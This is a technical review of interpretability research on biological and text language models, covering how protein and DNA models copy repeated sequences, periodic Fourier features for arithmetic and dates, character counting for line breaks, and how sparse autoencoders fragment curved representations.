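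where $x_{-i}$ is the sequence with letter $i$ hidden. A value of 1 means that the model was certain of every letter and always right. A model that gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would score 20, and one that was certain of half the letters and gave the other half a probability of 1/4 would score 2. Autoregressive models, which predict each letter from the preceding ones only, have an ordinary perplexity with the same formula, except that $x_{-i}$ becomes the letters before position $i$.

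Biologists care about the likelihood a model assigns to a protein sequence because sequences with high likelihoods (low perplexities) tend to do better in laboratory measurements of fitness, meaning how well a protein works. Some protein designers therefore use the likelihood to guide their search.

Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, first asked which natural sequences ESM2 scores best. They split a diverse set of proteins into 76,361 domains, the units that proteins are built from, and estimated the pseudo-perplexity of each with a fast approximation. A significant proportion of the domains with a pseudo-perplexity between 1 and 1.5 consisted of repeated motifs. They judged this by eye, so they took it only as the basis for a hypothesis, which they tested in the rest of the paper.

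### Doubling a protein

In their main experiment, Kantroo and colleagues appended a copy of each of 1,000 domains shorter than 400 amino acids to itself, then calculated the exact pseudo-perplexity by hiding one amino acid at a time. The pseudo-perplexity fell to about 1, the lowest possible value, for both the 650-million-weight and 8-million-weight versions of ESM2, so the effect does not require a large model.

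They then replaced the domains with random strings of amino acids of the same lengths. A single random string had a much higher pseudo-perplexity than a natural domain, as expected, but placing a second copy next to it again lowered the value to about 1. Knowledge of proteins can't help a model predict random amino acids, so the information must have come from the other copy. Under the usual interpretation, where a lower pseudo-perplexity means a better protein, a doubled random string would rank above almost all natural proteins.

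ProGen2-M, an autoregressive transformer, had a large drop but no collapse. This is what the definition predicts, because the model has no earlier copy to consult while it reads the first one. If the first copy has perplexity $P$ and the model predicts the second perfectly, the average over both copies is

$$\exp\big(\tfrac12 \ln P + \tfrac12 \cdot 0\big) = \sqrt{P},$$

so a perplexity of 16 would fall to 4. In practice it should stay a little higher, since the model needs to read a few letters of the second copy before it can recognise it.

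### Looking up the matching letter

To test how ESM2 uses the second copy, Kantroo and colleagues hid its letters one at a time. One of their examples is a short stretch of protein that binds calmodulin, with tryptophan at position 13. When they gave ESM2 a single copy with that letter hidden, it assigned the highest probabilities to phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan, which all have large water-repelling side chains. With a second copy added, it predicted tryptophan with certainty. The uncertainty returned when they also hid position 13 of the second copy, but not when they hid a different position in that copy instead. The pattern held across several thousand domains.

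Kantroo and colleagues also changed the matching letter instead of hiding it. With lysine at position 13 of the second copy, ESM2 predicted lysine for the hidden letter with near certainty, although lysine is charged and fits the position badly. Across thousands of domains, the prediction followed whatever letter was at the matching position. This effect was weaker for tryptophan and cysteine, the two rarest amino acids in proteins, but only in natural domains. They take this to mean that learned expectations still have some influence when copying dominates.

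ESM2 can use inexact repeats. It gave a mutated domain a much lower pseudo-perplexity when the original was beside it than when it was alone, even if half the positions differed. It could also match identical random strings as short as 10 amino acids across hundreds of unrelated amino acids. The repeated unit could be up to about 1,000 amino acids long.

A further test shows that copying can create a periodic signal. Kantroo and colleagues made pairs of random strings that agreed at every other position, so that no two neighbouring positions both matched. ESM2 still gave a high probability to the letter at the matching position in the other string, even where that letter was wrong. The probability of the correct letter therefore rose and fell every two positions, although neither string had a period. Something similar could happen in DNA. Two old copies of a gene usually differ most at the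 third position of each codon, because many changes there do not change the protein. A model that copied between them would be right more often at the first two positions, so the probability it gave to the correct letter would have a three-letter period even if it had learned nothing about codons.

Copying also affected the model's internal representations. Kantroo and colleagues trained small networks to recover the predictions for each position of a protein from ESM2's final vectors. The networks did worse with vectors from a protein repeated two to five times than with vectors from a protein followed by random letters, and the loss grew with the number of copies. One likely reason is that a vector needing to store only the copied letter need not encode which other amino acids would fit. This result comes from a single regression task and may not carry over to other uses of the vectors.

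These experiments measure likelihood and do not compare scores for natural repeat proteins with measured fitness. They show that copying can give high likelihood to a sequence with little or no fitness, since a doubled random string is very unlikely to be a working protein. The size of the error on real proteins with repeated domains is still unknown.

### Why architecture matters

CARP is the most relevant comparison for small convolutional networks because it is also convolutional and has no attention layers. It learned from proteins by the same masked prediction as ESM2. With 640 million weights, it is far larger than the networks in most of the preceding sections. Kantroo and colleagues also tested LC-PLM, which is based on BiMamba-S, a design that carries a compressed memory along the sequence in both directions.

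| Model | Type | Weights | Response to repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | Transformer, masked | 8 million and 650 million | Certainty on doubled domains and doubled random strings |
| ProGen2-M | Transformer, autoregressive | not compared by size | Large drop in perplexity |
| CARP | Convolutional, masked | 640 million | Certainty only for units shorter than about 70 amino acids |
| LC-PLM | BiMamba-S, masked | 1.4 billion | Gradual decline, even for units of 5 to 9 amino acids repeated 32 times |

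Size does not explain these differences, since the smallest model in the table copies and the largest does not copy fully. But there is only one model of each non-transformer design, and the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

CARP's limit of 70 amino acids reflects what the network learned to do with distant amino acids, not simply the size of its receptive field. Repeating random units of 20 amino acids brought its pseudo-perplexity down to about 1. For units of 100, the value fell only slowly as the number of copies rose from one to four. In a random sequence, only another copy, at least 100 amino acids away, could have lowered it, so CARP's receptive field must reach that far.

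The difference between the operations may explain this. An attention layer compares the surroundings of the hidden letter with those of every other position and copies from the best match, however far away it is. A convolutional filter has fixed weights at fixed offsets. To copy from 30 letters away, a convolutional network needs units that check for a match at exactly that distance, and other units for 31 and 32. Short distances are easier to cover and more common in training data, so the network might learn them first. Kantroo and colleagues did not examine CARP's internal workings, though they recommend doing so.

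Distance cannot explain LC-PLM's behaviour, because the rule "repeat the letter from five positions back" would predict a five-letter repeat perfectly, and the model had plenty of opportunity to use it over 32 copies. A memory of limited size may blur the exact identity of earlier letters, but nobody appears to have tested this.

How the CARP result applies to small networks depends on their training task. A convolutional language model could assign an inflated likelihood to a CA tract, because the two-letter repeat unit fits into almost any receptive field. A network like Basset assigns no likelihood to sequences, because it is trained to predict chromatin accessibility rather than nucleotides.

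### Heads and neurons that detect repeats

In text models, researchers call the parts that do this kind of copying induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as attention heads that search for an earlier occurrence of the current word, attend to the word that followed it, and make that word more likely to come next. *Induction Meets Biology* investigated whether protein models work the same way, using ESM-C with 600 million weights and ESM-3, which has 1.4 billion weights and also learned from protein structures.

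The tests used three sets of protein sequences, with each sequence containing one segment twice. The first set had 20,000 random sequences of 200 amino acids, with repeated segments of 10 to 30. The second had 5,317 natural proteins with identical repeats, and the third had 17,939 natural proteins with repeats that differed at up to half of their positions. Both models had to predict one hidden amino acid in one of the two copies. In the imperfect repeats, the hidden amino acid was always next to a mismatch, where prediction is harder. Both models were right at least 99% of the time on exact repeats and about 79% of the time on imperfect ones.

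To find which parts of the network mattered, they made a counterfactual version of each sequence by replacing every letter of the intact copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute. They then estimated how much the log probability of the right answer would change if a given head or feed-forward block took its value from the counterfactual. They used integrated gradients for this, but along a path between two internal activations instead of from a baseline to the input. The result is an attribution map of the network's parts.

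To check the ranking, they kept only the highest-scoring parts working and gave all the others their counterfactual values. If $\bar L_c$ is the average log probability of the right answer in this reduced network, its faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{\bar L_c - \bar L_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\bar L_{\text{full}} - \bar L_{\text{counterfactual}}},$$

which is 1 if the selected parts explain the whole effect and 0 if they explain none of it. In ESM-3, about 14% of the heads and blocks reached 0.85 on exact repeats, and about 17% did so on imperfect ones. ESM-C needed about a quarter of its parts for every task. The set of parts found on imperfect repeats also worked on exact ones, but the sets found on exact repeats did not fully work on imperfect ones. The models therefore seem to have one general mechanism for repeats, with extra parts for mismatches.

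Only 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 attention heads appeared in this mechanism consistently. Clustering them by behaviour gave three groups:

- 99 heads attend to positions at a fixed distance from the hidden letter.
- 43 heads attend to particular amino acids.
- The remaining 7 are induction heads, which attend from the hidden letter to the matching position in the other copy.

ESM-C had 62, 28 and 12 heads in the same groups. The researchers converted each layer's output into amino acid probabilities to see when the answer emerged. Induction heads in the middle layers were the first parts to favour the correct amino acid. The fixed-distance heads had little direct effect on the answer but supplied information to other parts.

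About 3% of the neurons in each relevant block of ESM-3 were enough to recover most of the effect. The researchers labelled these neurons by testing how well each one's activation separated letters with a given property from the rest. Many responded to one amino acid or to groups of amino acids that often replace each other in evolution, which helps explain how the model aligns copies that have diverged. From the middle layers onwards, some neurons were more active inside repeats. These often reduced the probability of the right answer, so they partly suppress copying.

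The evidence for the heads' role is stronger than a resemblance in attention patterns would be, because the researchers intervened on the activations. The evidence for the neuron labels is weaker, because they chose the list of properties in advance. They also analysed only the cases the models got right.

The mechanism works less well on short, imperfect repeats and next to insertions or deletions. ESM-3's accuracy was 45% on imperfect repeats of up to 10 letters with 25% to 50% mismatches, compared with 96% on repeats of 26 letters or more. Next to an insertion or deletion, accuracy fell to 43% for ESM-3 and 48% for ESM-C. The doubling experiments on mutated copies also included insertions and deletions, but Kantroo and colleagues averaged over the whole copy, where most letters are not beside a gap, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

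The biggest limitation of *Induction Meets Biology* for understanding tracts like CACACA is its choice of sequences. Before looking for natural repeats, the study masked regions with little variety in their letters, including short-period repeats, and it kept only proteins with exactly two copies of a repeat. Its findings therefore explain how ESM-3 and ESM-C copy from one distant segment. A tandem repeat may use the same heads, or may rely more on the fixed-distance heads, since a head that always attends seven letters back already points to the right letter in a repeat with period 7.

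### Tests on RNA and DNA models

For RNA, Kantroo and colleagues repeated the doubling experiment with two sizes of the transformer RiNALMo. When they appended a direct copy to a random sequence, both models' predictions became nearly certain. When they instead appended the reverse complement, which can pair with the original strand to form a hairpin, the model with 650 million weights again became nearly certain, but the one with 33.5 million improved only partly. Appending the sequence only reversed or only complemented helped neither model. Hairpins are common in natural RNA and the other two patterns are not, so the models appear to copy only through relations that are common in their training data.

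The largest test on DNA comes from Evo 2, which learned to predict the next letter from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, hid a random "needle" of 100 letters in random DNA and placed an exact copy of it at the end. They then changed each letter $i$ of the needle and measured $C_{i,j}$, the size of the change in the model's output at position $j$. The retrieval score is the average effect on the matching letters,

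$$r = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=0}^{99} C_{a+i,\;q+i},$$

where $a$ and $q$ are the starting positions of the needle and its copy. Evo 2 passed their threshold of 0.8 with up to about a million letters of surrounding DNA, although they had set this threshold by looking at examples.

This is good evidence that Evo 2 uses an earlier copy. It does not show how much the copy raises the likelihood, because the score measures the size of a change but not its direction. Without a copy, the log probability of a random DNA letter is at best $\ln(1/4) \approx -1.39$ on average, so perfect copying of a 100-letter needle would add about 139 to a sequence's log-likelihood.

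A related problem arose in training Evo 2, because much of a eukaryotic genome consists of repeats, many of them scattered copies of transposable elements. Brixi and colleagues gave letters in annotated repeats a tenth of the normal weight in the loss. If half of a batch is repetitive, the repeats then supply about 9% of the total weight (0.05/0.55). In a controlled comparison, this improved performance on later tasks, and they cite earlier work in which it made likelihoods more comparable between repetitive and other DNA. The weighting reduces the incentive to learn common repeat families, but it doesn't stop the model from copying within its input, as the needle test confirms.

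Evo 2 can also do more than copy. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave it examples of a rule that turns one string of eight binary digits into another, with two DNA letters standing for 0 and 1, and tested it on a new string. Across 100 rules and with 128 examples, the versions with 7 and 40 billion weights got more than 40% of the answers exactly right. The largest version scored 62.5% on each of two rules, copying the string and flipping every digit, and the second cannot be done by copying alone. Each rule had only eight trials, so 62.5% means five correct answers, but a random guess would be right once in 256.

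Breslow and colleagues leave to future work which circuits are responsible. Evo 2 combines attention with several kinds of convolution, so neither test shows which component does the copying, and the findings on ESM-3's heads may not apply to it. Evo 2 is an even less direct comparison for a small convolutional network than CARP is.

### Attribution maps on repeated letters

Overlapping matches of the CACACA filter inflated the scores of individual letters in (CA)₆, whereas copying in a language model inflates the likelihood of the whole sequence. Both numbers describe their models correctly, but it is a mistake to read the letter scores as the strength of a motif or the likelihood as the quality of a protein.

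Copying also distorts per-letter scores. A common way to score a mutation with a masked model is to hide the letter and take the logarithm of the new letter's probability divided by the old one's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a lone domain the model gives tryptophan a probability of 0.4, phenylalanine 0.2 and lysine 0.01. Changing tryptophan to phenylalanine then scores −0.7, and changing it to lysine scores −3.7, which correctly marks lysine as the worse fit. In a doubled domain, the model might give tryptophan 0.99 and divide the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other 19 amino acids, so both changes score −7.5. If this happened throughout the domain, every position would look equally important, and the scores would no longer separate harmful mutations from mild ones. This illustrates why Kantroo and colleagues warn that models may give unreliable mutation profiles for real protein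 families with repeated domains.

Maps of how nucleotides affect each other can miss repeats that a model predicts confidently. In *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025) applied in silico mutagenesis to 14 DNA and RNA language models, recording the largest change that any substitution at one position caused in the log odds of the nucleotides at another. In the promoter of the yeast gene *SMT3*, their model predicted runs of A or T as confidently as binding motifs, but only the motifs appeared in the map as dense blocks of mutual dependence. The nucleotides in a long run are redundant, whereas changing one nucleotide in a motif can ruin the whole site.

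Tomaz da Silva and colleagues used this difference. They scored each stretch of six letters by the lower quartile of its internal dependencies, and these scores picked out yeast binding sites about as well as scanning for known motifs. Binding sites generally scored higher than annotated repeats. This helps in finding motifs, but the method gives redundant letters low scores whether or not they have a function. The yeast runs of A that McAnany and colleagues linked to nucleosome positions would probably score poorly. The benchmark could not penalise missing them, because it counted only matches to known motifs near binding peaks as correct.

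Periods also appear in these substitution maps for biological reasons. When Brixi and colleagues mutated the letters around the start codons of about a thousand genes in most of their 36 species, the average change in Evo 2's likelihood followed a three-letter pattern, with the smallest change at the third position of each codon. Lining up the genes at the start codon preserves this pattern in the average. Copying between old duplicates of a gene could add to the pattern, but is unlikely to explain it across so many genes.

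Researchers have studied repeats in protein and DNA language models using substitutions, and *Induction Meets Biology* has applied integrated gradients to the models' internal parts. None of these studies checks gradient-based maps of the input letters, such as those from integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, against a known answer on a repeat. Zhou and colleagues ran both methods on DNA language models, but they studied protein-binding sites and planted no repeats.

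A random sequence followed by a copy of itself would make a good test of attribution methods, because substituting letters can establish which ones the prediction depends on. If a researcher hides one letter in ESM2's input and attributes the prediction to the other letters, the matching letter in the other copy should receive the most credit, and the neighbours that identify the match should receive some. An attribution map that misses the matching letter is wrong, even if it is smooth and satisfies completeness. With three or more copies, the researcher would need to change all the matching letters together, because the copies are redundant.

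## Periodic features in transformers trained on text

Researchers have studied periodic features more closely in transformers trained on text than in DNA networks. Most of these features repeat with a quantity that a word stands for, such as a number or a day of the week, rather than with position in the sequence. For example, a model may represent 17 and 27 similarly because both end in 7, wherever they appear in a sentence. These features are therefore poor evidence about how often a small convolutional network learns a periodic pattern along DNA. The methods carry over better, because some experiments test whether a model uses a period that appears in its Fourier spectrum.

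### Addition as rotation

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. In Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token. Part of the embedding of a number $n$ behaves like a circular feature, with coordinates $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ for periods $T$ = 2, 5 and 10. The feature is periodic in the value of the number, not in its position in the text.

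On such circles, addition becomes rotation. With $T = 10$, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 lies at 252 degrees and 8 at 288 degrees. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180. The digit at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 15. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates, since

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta .$$

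The point for 7 is (−0.31, −0.95) and the point for 8 is (0.31, −0.95). The formulas combine them into (−1, 0), the point for 5.

The tens digit needs a longer period. With $T = 100$, 7 and 8 lie at 25.2 and 28.8 degrees, and these angles add up to 54 degrees, the angle for 15. But neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 15 into 14 or 16. The circle with $T = 2$ prevents this because it puts 15 on the opposite side from 14 and 16.

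The idea comes from small networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113. According to *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), these networks placed the numbers on circles and rotated them to get the answer. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) adds a causal test on similar tasks. The researchers applied a two-dimensional Fourier transform to a layer's activations for every pair of numbers. Keeping only the mean and five Fourier components preserved the models' solution, and the models needed those components to perform well. This is strong evidence of periodic features in networks whose whole task is modular arithmetic.

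Large language models learn arithmetic only as a by-product of predicting text. In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported similar periodic features in several of these models, including GPT-J and Phi-2. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the feed-forward layers used features with long periods to approximate the size of the answer, and the attention layers used features with short periods to compute remainders, such as the last digit.

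### The same spectrum without the same content

Fu and colleagues asked how much a Fourier spectrum reveals about what a model has learned. They computed the Fourier spectrum of the embeddings $e(n)$ of the numbers 0 to 999 along $n$, summing the power over all embedding components.

Every model examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The models included transformers such as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, other designs such as Mamba, and GloVe, an older method that derives word vectors from how often words occur together. A plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

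To test whether the embeddings also held usable information, Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

A score of 0% means the classifier does no better than chance, and 100% means it is always right. At $T = 10$, a score of 85% means the classifier gets the last digit right about 87% of the time. To make the comparison fair, the models all had about 300 million weights and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text.

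| System | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Odd or even ($T = 2$) | Last digit ($T = 10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network | yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | yes | chance | chance |
| Number frequencies, no model | yes | chance | chance |

The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, yet the classifier could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. Fu and colleagues proved that some power at period $T$ or its harmonics is necessary for a linear classifier to beat chance, but that no amount is sufficient.

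A simple version of their construction shows why. Let the embedding be a single number, $e(n) = r + Bm$, where $r$ is 0 for even $n$ and 1 for odd $n$, and $m$ counts the pairs (0,1), (2,3) and so on. If $B = 0$, all even numbers lie at 0 and all odd numbers at 1, so any cutoff between 0 and 1 separates them. If $B = 5$, the embeddings are 0, 1, 5, 6, 10, 11 and so on. The power at period 2 is the same, because every odd number is still 1 above its even partner, but the best cutoff classifies only 501 of the 1,000 numbers correctly. Similarly, in the LSTM, differences between numbers with the same last digit were much larger than the differences between digits.

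Fu and colleagues then changed the training text to find out what the transformer's number structure depends on. The peaks stayed nearly the same in every version, but the classifier's success varied.

| Change to the training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0% |
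| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same frequencies | chance |

The transformer learns about last digits partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. The frequencies alone produce the peaks but none of the usable structure.

An LSTM with 4 layers did no better than one with 12, but adding residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, helped. The effect of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, varied by model. The transformer scored 85.4% with Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW.

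The periodic features that transformers learned from addition problems alone depended on the number base and on how the tokenizer divided the numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer splits a nine-digit number into three tokens of three digits, so each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. Models trained on such problems developed clear circles for periods 2, 5 and 10. Sums that fit in a single token involve no remainder, and models trained on them had spectra that varied from run to run. Training on addition in base 15 produced usable features for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced none.

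These comparisons are well controlled, but a successful classifier shows only that the information is present and easy to read. Another result suggests that the structure is useful. When both transformers were trained further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one first trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one first trained on randomly drawn numbers. However, the random numbers may have harmed more than just the circles.

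The method would suit DNA models. Coding sequence has a spectral peak at period 3 because its letter composition is uneven, just as numbers in text have one at period 10 because of their frequencies. Predicting codon position from a small network's activations with a classifier would be a stricter test than looking for a peak at period 3, particularly if the prediction failed with an untrained copy of the network.

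### Months, weekdays and base 10

Language models also represent months and weekdays as circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and later converting 14 to February, instead of rotating along a circle of 12 months. It calculates the sum with the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, which has periods of 2, 5 and 10.

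The model's errors support this account. It was right every time when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 55% when the sum passed 12. Rotation along a 12-month circle would work equally well in both cases.

Feucht and colleagues also transplanted activations between prompts. They searched for a subspace of at most 16 dimensions that held the answer at the final token, then replaced its contents with those from another prompt. Transplants from addition problems into questions about months, weekdays and hours gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, they were about as accurate as the unmodified model. Transplants from month questions into addition problems produced the underlying sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even when the model had answered the month question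 wrongly, the transplant produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

They then tested the Fourier features directly. For each period, they trained one linear probe to predict the sine of the sum and another to predict the cosine, using only problems of the form "a+b=". To steer a month question towards a new sum $n'$, they read off the current values $\hat s$ and $\hat c$ and replaced them with

$$\alpha r \sin(2\pi n'/T) \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha r \cos(2\pi n'/T), \qquad r = \sqrt{\hat s^2 + \hat c^2},$$

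for several periods at once. Changing the sum from 7 to 6 in "four months after March", for example, should change the answer from July to June.

The probes were not trained on questions about months, weekdays or hours, but steering with them shifted probability towards the intended answer on average in all three tasks. Feucht and colleagues show these shifts as heatmaps and give no success rate. The intervention also needed $\alpha = 10$, which makes the circle ten times its natural size, and its effect varied between prompts. It worked for "seven months after January" with most targets but largely failed for "three months after January". The steering is good evidence that the features have some effect, but it does not establish that they determine the answer.

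In the feed-forward part of layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons behind the features, about 0.2% of the total, whose output lay mostly in the subspace for the sum. Each responded periodically as the sum increased, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and wrote to the circle with the same period. The table gives the model's accuracy for offsets within one cycle, and for sums of numbers up to 100.

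| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 neurons active in this part | The 28 neurons switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Two of these neurons encode whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only those two moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, as one would expect if the period-2 feature distinguishes 15 from 14 and 16.

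The results are convincing for Llama-3.1-8B, but the study covers only this model, and the researchers chose the cutoff for the 28 neurons by eye. Feucht and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays. The transplant results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked most consistently with Saturday as 0.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found a much smaller effect in a different test. In several newer open models, probes read a period-10 wave from the representation of a count. But rotating that wave changed the answer in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, no more often than rotating a random plane, and the new answer never matched the target. In all but two of the models, the probes read the wave no better than a calculation from an ordinary linear readout of the count, so a probe can find a period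 in a representation that has none.

Differences in method could explain the conflict between the two studies. Feucht and colleagues changed at least three periods together and enlarged the circles, while the study with the negative result rotated only one period. If the circles for periods 2 and 5 still encode the old digit, they would counteract the change. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Separately, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B made its waves at periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 fit ideal circles more closely, with little change at most other short periods.

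### Counting characters in a line

The closest parallel in text to a periodic feature along DNA comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). The paper studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Tokens aren't labeled with their length, so the model has to count the characters since the last line break, work out the line width from earlier lines and estimate whether the next word will fit.

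The character count gives the position within a line and restarts at every line break. In text wrapped at 40 characters, a feature that responds to counts between 20 and 30 is active once per line, so its activation is periodic along the sequence. The period depends on the input, and the same feature would be active half as often if the lines were 80 characters long. Gurnee and colleagues also found features for particular columns of a table, which are active once per row, so their period depends on the input too.

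A dictionary of 10 million features, learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, contains ten features for the character count. Each covers a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Most counts activate two features. The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between these averages. The ten features mark points along the curve, and mixing neighbouring features reproduces the stretches between them.

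A curve can represent 150 distinguishable counts without the very long vectors or very small gaps that a straight line would need. The model can also rotate a curve with a matrix, and does so to detect the end of a line. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a small offset. These heads then attend more to the previous line break when the count is just below the width. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

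Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve in two ways. First, they removed its subspace from one early layer, which greatly increased the prediction error only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they removed a random subspace of the same size. They report the sizes of these effects only in plots.

In the second test, they changed the count in a prompt that stood at 42 characters. They replaced the average activation for the real count with the average for another count $c$,

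$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c ,$$

in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Restricting the change to the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the subspace shows that it matters for line breaks in general, and the substitution shows, on one prompt, that the model reads a count from it. Together they are strong causal evidence, though for a single model.

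The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters @@, which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting @@ into ordinary prose without changing the line length drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

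### Ringing

The curve produces a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, which someone could mistake for periodicity. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, but as the counts get further apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again. An image of the similarities therefore has a broad diagonal band with faint parallel bands on either side.

Ringing arises when a model packs many positions into few dimensions. Suppose that we want to place positions around a circle so that each is similar only to its near neighbours. With as many dimensions as positions, this is easy. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest waves in the similarity curve, which for a narrow peak are the longest. With five dimensions and nearly equal weights, the similarity of two positions at an angle $\theta$ is

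$$s(\theta) = \tfrac15\,\big(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta\big).$$

The similarity is 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 72, about −0.25 at 104, 0 at 144 and 0.2 at 180. The intended similarity at 180 degrees is zero, so the positive value there comes only from the missing dimensions.

The same effect could appear in Gram matrices of biological models, where a stripe parallel to the main diagonal might come from a compressed position code rather than a period in the molecule. The spacing of the stripes could help distinguish the two, because Haiku's bands widen as the count grows, while the period of a regular helix stays the same along its length. Ringing probably does not explain the seven-residue stripes in ESM-C, which appear in long helices.

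### Position codes and repetition features

Some transformers have periodic signals built into their input. The original transformer adds sine and cosine waves of each token's position. Later models can learn a similar code. Gurnee and colleagues review earlier work which found that GPT-2's learned position vectors form a rippled helix with ringing. They also cite studies that found neurons and sparse autoencoder features for absolute token position. A periodic pattern in a transformer could therefore come from its position code, regardless of the text. An ordinary convolutional network has no position code, so this explanation does not apply to it.

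Features for repeated text are distinct from periodic features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders for the Qwen language models, includes features related to repetition. The Qwen team steered them to make a model produce endless repetition, which is normally rare, and used these outputs as negative examples in further training. The steering is causal evidence that some directions promote repetition, but it doesn't show that the directions are periodic. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes earlier work by Hiraoka and Inui on neurons that track how long a repetition has lasted. Their activation increases from one cycle to the next instead of returning to the same value once per cycle. Protein models may spread information about repetition across more neurons, since *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) found no small set of neurons that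 correlated strongly with repetitive output.

### One curve, many features

Splitting a curve among several features could distort attribution. Researchers who study large models often compute attribution graphs, which score the influence of learned features on each other and on the output. If ten features together represent one character count, each gets only part of the credit. Suppose the count contributes 1.0 to a prediction, divided equally between two active features, and a single feature for the next word contributes 0.6. The next-word feature then ranks first, although the count contributes more. Averaging over many prompts increases the distortion, because different pairs of features are active at different counts.

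The shares can also have opposite signs. Suppose a sparse autoencoder represents a circle by three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. It reconstructs a value at 60 degrees as the sum of the first two directions. If the next step of the computation reads the circle along 330 degrees, the first direction contributes $\cos 30° = 0.87$ and the second contributes $\cos 150° = -0.87$. An attribution graph would show two strong, opposing influences, although the value contributes nothing, because 60 and 330 degrees are at right angles.

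*ADAG* (2026), which introduces a method for describing attribution graphs automatically, reports often finding features with similar inputs but opposing effects on the output, which may be a sign of this in real models. It treats these features as doing different jobs, and its grouping is designed to keep them apart, which could separate features that belong to the same circle. The paper did not investigate whether the opposing features were parts of a curve.

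The splitting itself is better documented. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data made by adding up known curves and surfaces. When the autoencoder could use about four features per input, a compact group of features covered each shape. With fewer, it split shapes among unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant features became active for each point. They found similar fragmentation in a real language model and argue that this explains why steering a single feature often works badly, since it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

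Findings differ on how far the splitting goes. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), autoencoders trained on points from a circle could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more features, each active less often. A larger dictionary might therefore use features for finer slices of a curve at the expense of rarer concepts. Gurnee and colleagues did not find this for the character count, where dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges. They did see some splitting by line width, with separate features for the same count in long and short lines.

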